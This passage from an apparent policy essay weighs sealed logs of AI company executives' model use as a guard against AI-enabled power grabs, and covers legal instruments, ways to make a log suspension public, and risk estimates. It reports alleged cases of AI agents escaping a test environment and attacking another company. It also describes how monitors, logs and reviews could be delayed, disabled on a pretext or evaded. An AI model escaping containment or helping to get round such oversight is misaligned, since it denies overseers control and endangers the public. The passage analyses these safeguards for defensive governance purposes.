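Opening the log early could have a larger effect than these figures imply if the plan depends on a bluff. For example, a chief executive might have asked a model how to make it look as though the generals had already agreed. Those entries would be very damaging to the plan if the generals read them before the announcement, but might be only of historical interest afterwards.

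An attack by AI agents could end before the log is opened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. By OpenAI's own account, as described in the complaint, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. Nobody has alleged that an executive ordered this attack. But the opening procedure in the example of the engineer and the board takes more than a week, so a deliberate attack of the same length would be over before the key holders voted.

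Other plans are slower. An executive who built a secret loyalty into AI models might have to wait years for governments or armies to adopt them, and would probably leave many entries in the log.

### Opportunists and gradual abuse

Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards can work even if a determined leader could remove them. They suggest that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves able to. They also think the most plausible usurpers start out wanting much less power than they end up with. In the interview, Davidson said that chief executives will quite likely want to increase their power at the margin, and that there are few effective checks on them in practice.

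A sealed log should deter this kind of offender fairly well. An executive who has no plan yet must decide whether to ask the first improper question, knowing that an outsider will hold a copy before the answer appears. Executives also lose little by stopping at that point, because they have not done anything yet. A short reminder at each login would help, since people who act on impulse may forget about a log that nobody mentions.

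However, the argument about opportunists supports restricting access more than it supports keeping records. Davidson and colleagues hope to prevent leaders from drifting into a position where seizing power is easy. A log leaves them in that position and only makes seizing power riskier. It could even backfire by giving someone who has already typed something incriminating a reason to gain control of the log.

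### Would other safeguards do more?

Critics can fairly object that a sealed log would be read too late, and that someone should review dangerous requests as they arrive. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding has a 30-minute review delay. Three key holders would struggle to meet, weigh the evidence and unlock the log in that time.

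The usual reply to critics who want live review is that reviewers who work for the chief executive can come under pressure, and that constant reading exposes a lot of innocent business. Live review can also fail without any pressure. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. But the critics are right about a few kinds of request. If an executive asks to switch off a monitor or to use a powerful model without safeguards, an alert should go at once to the company's security staff and to someone outside the company. The sealed log can cover all other requests.

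A model that refuses to help with a coup stops the plan without anyone having to read the log. Davidson and colleagues also want models to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for such help. An alert would be far quicker than waiting for a human witness to come forward, and it would work even if the executive had told nobody.

But executives may have access to models without safeguards, and refusals work poorly against a plan made up of harmless-looking requests. As for alerts, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats covert whistleblowing by a model as a possible leak if it involves classified or sensitive information. The company could reduce that concern by setting up the alert channel openly, naming the recipient and limiting what the model may send, perhaps to a log entry number. The key holders could then read that entry to check whether the model had understood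 the conversation, which nobody could do reliably without a log.

Requiring a second person to approve sensitive access can prevent misuse, whereas a log only records it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers disclose whether they require several people to authorise sensitive operations. An independent approver who allowed one improper request in twenty would stop 95% of them, compared with 23% for the log in the gradual case. An approver whom the chief executive could dismiss might allow half.

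If a company will accept only one protection, two-person approval is probably better than the log for models without safeguards and for changes to how the company trains its models. But it would be impractical for forty ordinary questions a day. The approver also sees only the executive's stated reason for access, while the log records what the executive did with it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that two people could conspire, and both would then have reason to fear the log.

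**Sharing the capability.** A log does not remove the advantage of having a model that nobody else has. If directors, auditors, legislators and rival companies had access to equally good models, they could anticipate an executive's moves and respond. Davidson said in the interview that even two separate AI companies would provide much of the protection, because each company's systems could check the other's for secret loyalties.

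Wide sharing may well matter more than any log, but some capabilities are too dangerous to share widely. Davidson and colleagues would normally share strategic planning ability widely, but would first give hacking ability only to people securing critical systems. They would not share military capabilities widely, but want several government bodies to oversee their use. A log is most useful for restricted capabilities and unreleased models, which only a few people can use.

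Twenty executives who each had 10,000 conversations a year would add two million conversations to the log in ten years, and quite possibly none would reveal a plot. In that case, the executives would have risked theft and blackmail, and perhaps asked fewer awkward but useful questions, without any benefit.

The value of a log that rarely catches an attempt depends on how likely a seizure of power is. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, including coups by heads of state, but called the figure "very made up". If AI executives accounted for a fifth of that, the risk from them would be 2%. The chance that a log would prevent a coup would then be about one in 220 if it stopped 23% of attempts, or one in 17,000 if it stopped 0.3%.

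Given how much a coup would harm everyone else, the first figure seems to justify a substantial loss of privacy for a few very powerful people, but the second probably does not. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason to log only the models and tools that give executives unusual power.

### Who could end the scheme?

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who gets logging temporarily disabled on the pretext of a secret investigation into insider threats. A real executive might instead end the scheme lawfully by changing whatever requires the company to keep the log.

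Davidson and colleagues observe that company policies are easy to adopt and remove, while laws are hard to adopt and remove. The instruments in between differ in who must agree to a change and who would find out about it.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board policy | A majority of directors | One meeting | Directors and the staff who run the log |
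| Bylaw | Shareholders, and usually the board too | One meeting | Directors and shareholders, plus the public if the company is listed |
| Charter | The board and shareholders together | Days if a few people hold most votes, otherwise months | Anyone who checks the state's public filings |
| Contract with the custodian | The company and the custodian | At once if both agree, otherwise after a notice period | The custodian, and anyone the contract says it must tell |
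| Investor terms | The company and those investors | Days or weeks | The investors |
| Insurer terms | The company and the insurer | Usually at yearly renewal | The insurer |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general | Days or weeks | The attorney general, and the public if the text is public |
| Court-approved settlement | A judge | Usually months | Both sides and the public |
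| Licence condition | The agency that grants the licence | Days for a waiver, months for a new rule | The agency, and the public if it publishes its decisions |
| Statute | The legislature | Months or years | Almost everyone |

A promise backed by none of these would be weaker still. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to internal controls and outside evaluation, with an independent board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the signatories announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

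#### Boards, contracts and investors

Board policy is the quickest way to start or end a log. Giving a second board a veto over ending it would help only if different people sat on that board. Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. A chief executive who had won over one board would already have the support of most members of the other.

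A charter provision would be stronger if the charter also created a special share for the trust that pays the key holders and required the trust's consent to any change. Otherwise a founder with most of the votes could remove the provision almost as easily as a board policy.

The custodian's contract should run for several years and let the key holders enforce it. If only the company and the custodian are parties, they can agree to end it, and a custodian that depends on the company's fees might not object. The company could also break the contract and pay damages, which would be a trivial cost to someone trying to take over a country.

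Investors could make the log a condition of investing, but their special contractual rights often end when a company goes public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), and Anthropic had a prospectus by late September. Investors who want the log to last should get it into the charter before the offering. A company that described the log in its prospectus and then quietly stopped it would also risk shareholder lawsuits for misleading investors.

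Insurers could require a log before covering directors and officers against lawsuits. They might prefer not to, because the log could supply evidence for claims that insurers would have to pay.

#### Attorneys general

OpenAI already has agreements with state attorneys general that cover its governance. In October 2025, it signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Department of Justice about its restructuring. Delaware also agreed not to object to the restructuring and is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's governance rights. A similar clause could require notice before the company weakened or ended a sealed log.

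Delaware's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued two weeks later and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. An attorney general who wanted an executive's log entries could subpoena the log's custodian and key holders instead of depending on the company to find and produce them.

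A court-approved settlement is harder to undo than a memorandum. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 51 attorneys general that requires changes to Instagram and Facebook. It takes effect only when a court enters it as a consent judgment, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A company that breaks such a judgment can be held in contempt, and a new attorney general friendly to the company cannot cancel the judgment alone.

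A log would be hard to obtain because attorneys general can demand one only if they have a lawsuit against the company or it wants something else from them. California's suit against OpenAI is about how the company tests its models, so a settlement might reasonably cover records of internal use, but a log of executives' questions would be harder to justify.

#### Licences and statutes

The United States does not formally license frontier models, so there is no licence to which the government could attach a condition. The closest equivalent is a June 2026 executive order, under which a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework for government access to models up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls that framework secretive. A licence condition would be a poor safeguard if officials could waive it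 in secret, especially against an executive with allies in government.

A statute would be the hardest to remove, though Congress could override a state law without the state's consent. It has already tried to override state AI rules, as Duball notes, and a federal law could do so without replacing them. Even a law that is never overridden or repealed does little if the responsible agency doesn't enforce it.

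The best arrangement would probably combine several instruments, each requiring a different party's consent to end the log. Suppose an executive has a 50% chance of persuading the board, a 10% chance of persuading the custodian and a 5% chance of persuading an attorney general. If the three decide independently and all must agree, the chance of ending the log lawfully is 0.25%. The executive could still ignore all three and run a model without recording it, so the scheme also needs a way to make a sudden stop in logging obvious.

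### Making suspension a public event

The pretext in the AI Futures Project's scenario would be hard to challenge because security investigations often need secrecy. A company might have a good reason to stop sending entries to a custodian, for example if it discovered a spy there. But it never needs to let executives use powerful models unrecorded. It could send new entries to a standby custodian, or store them locally in encrypted form until the problem was over.

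The rules could therefore treat every suspension in the same way, whatever the reason:

1. Within an hour, the custodian tells the key holders, the independent directors and any attorney general who has an agreement with the company.
2. If neither the standby custodian nor local storage is working, the executives lose access to the logged models until recording resumes.
3. Within a day, the custodian announces publicly that it has stopped receiving entries. It doesn't have to say why.

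The second rule removes most of the benefit of a pretext for switching off the log, since doing so would also switch off the model. The rule has to be built into the software that runs the model, because a written rule would depend on the executive's own staff to carry it out.

The custodian could also publish a short daily notice confirming that entries were still arriving. If a government secretly ordered it to keep quiet about a suspension, it could stop publishing the notices. Some internet companies have used such regular statements to signal that they have received secret orders, though a government might try to force the custodian to keep publishing its notices.

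Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report whether they log all interactions with internal models. This would be a useful backup, because a company that had stopped logging would have to admit it or lie. But a quarterly report would be much too slow for a suspension that lasted a weekend.

Frequent public warnings would soon lose their effect, so the company should announce maintenance in advance and have enough backup equipment to make unplanned interruptions rare. Someone must also act on a warning, whether by suspending the executive, going to court or refusing to do the executive's work. Davidson and colleagues argue that transparency and shared decision-making are harder to remove because other powerful people would lose by their removal and could resist it. Directors, investors and officials who relied on the custodian's daily notice would have a similar reason to object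 if it stopped.

### Why leaders might accept the log

An honest executive could use the log to answer a false accusation. Suppose somebody leaks a forged conversation, dated 9 May, in which a chief executive asks the company's model how to blackmail a senator. The chief executive could ask the key holders to open every entry from that day. If the conversation was not among them, and the custodian's records showed no gap, the forgery would be hard to defend. The forger could still change the story and claim that the conversation took place on another company's model.

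For an executive's voluntary disclosure to be credible, the key holders should choose which entries to open, so that the executive cannot release only the flattering ones. They also should not treat a refusal to open the log as a sign of guilt. Otherwise, any rival could get around the triggers by inventing an accusation and challenging the executive to disprove it.

Leaders also have reasons to want each other's model use logged. Davidson and colleagues argue that even very powerful people have an interest in preventing a seizure of power if they don't know who will be in a position to attempt one. A chief executive who worries about what a rival might do with a much stronger model could agree to a log if the rival accepted one too. That agreement will be easiest to reach while several companies have similarly capable models, because the leader of a company far ahead would have less to fear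 from the others and more to give up.
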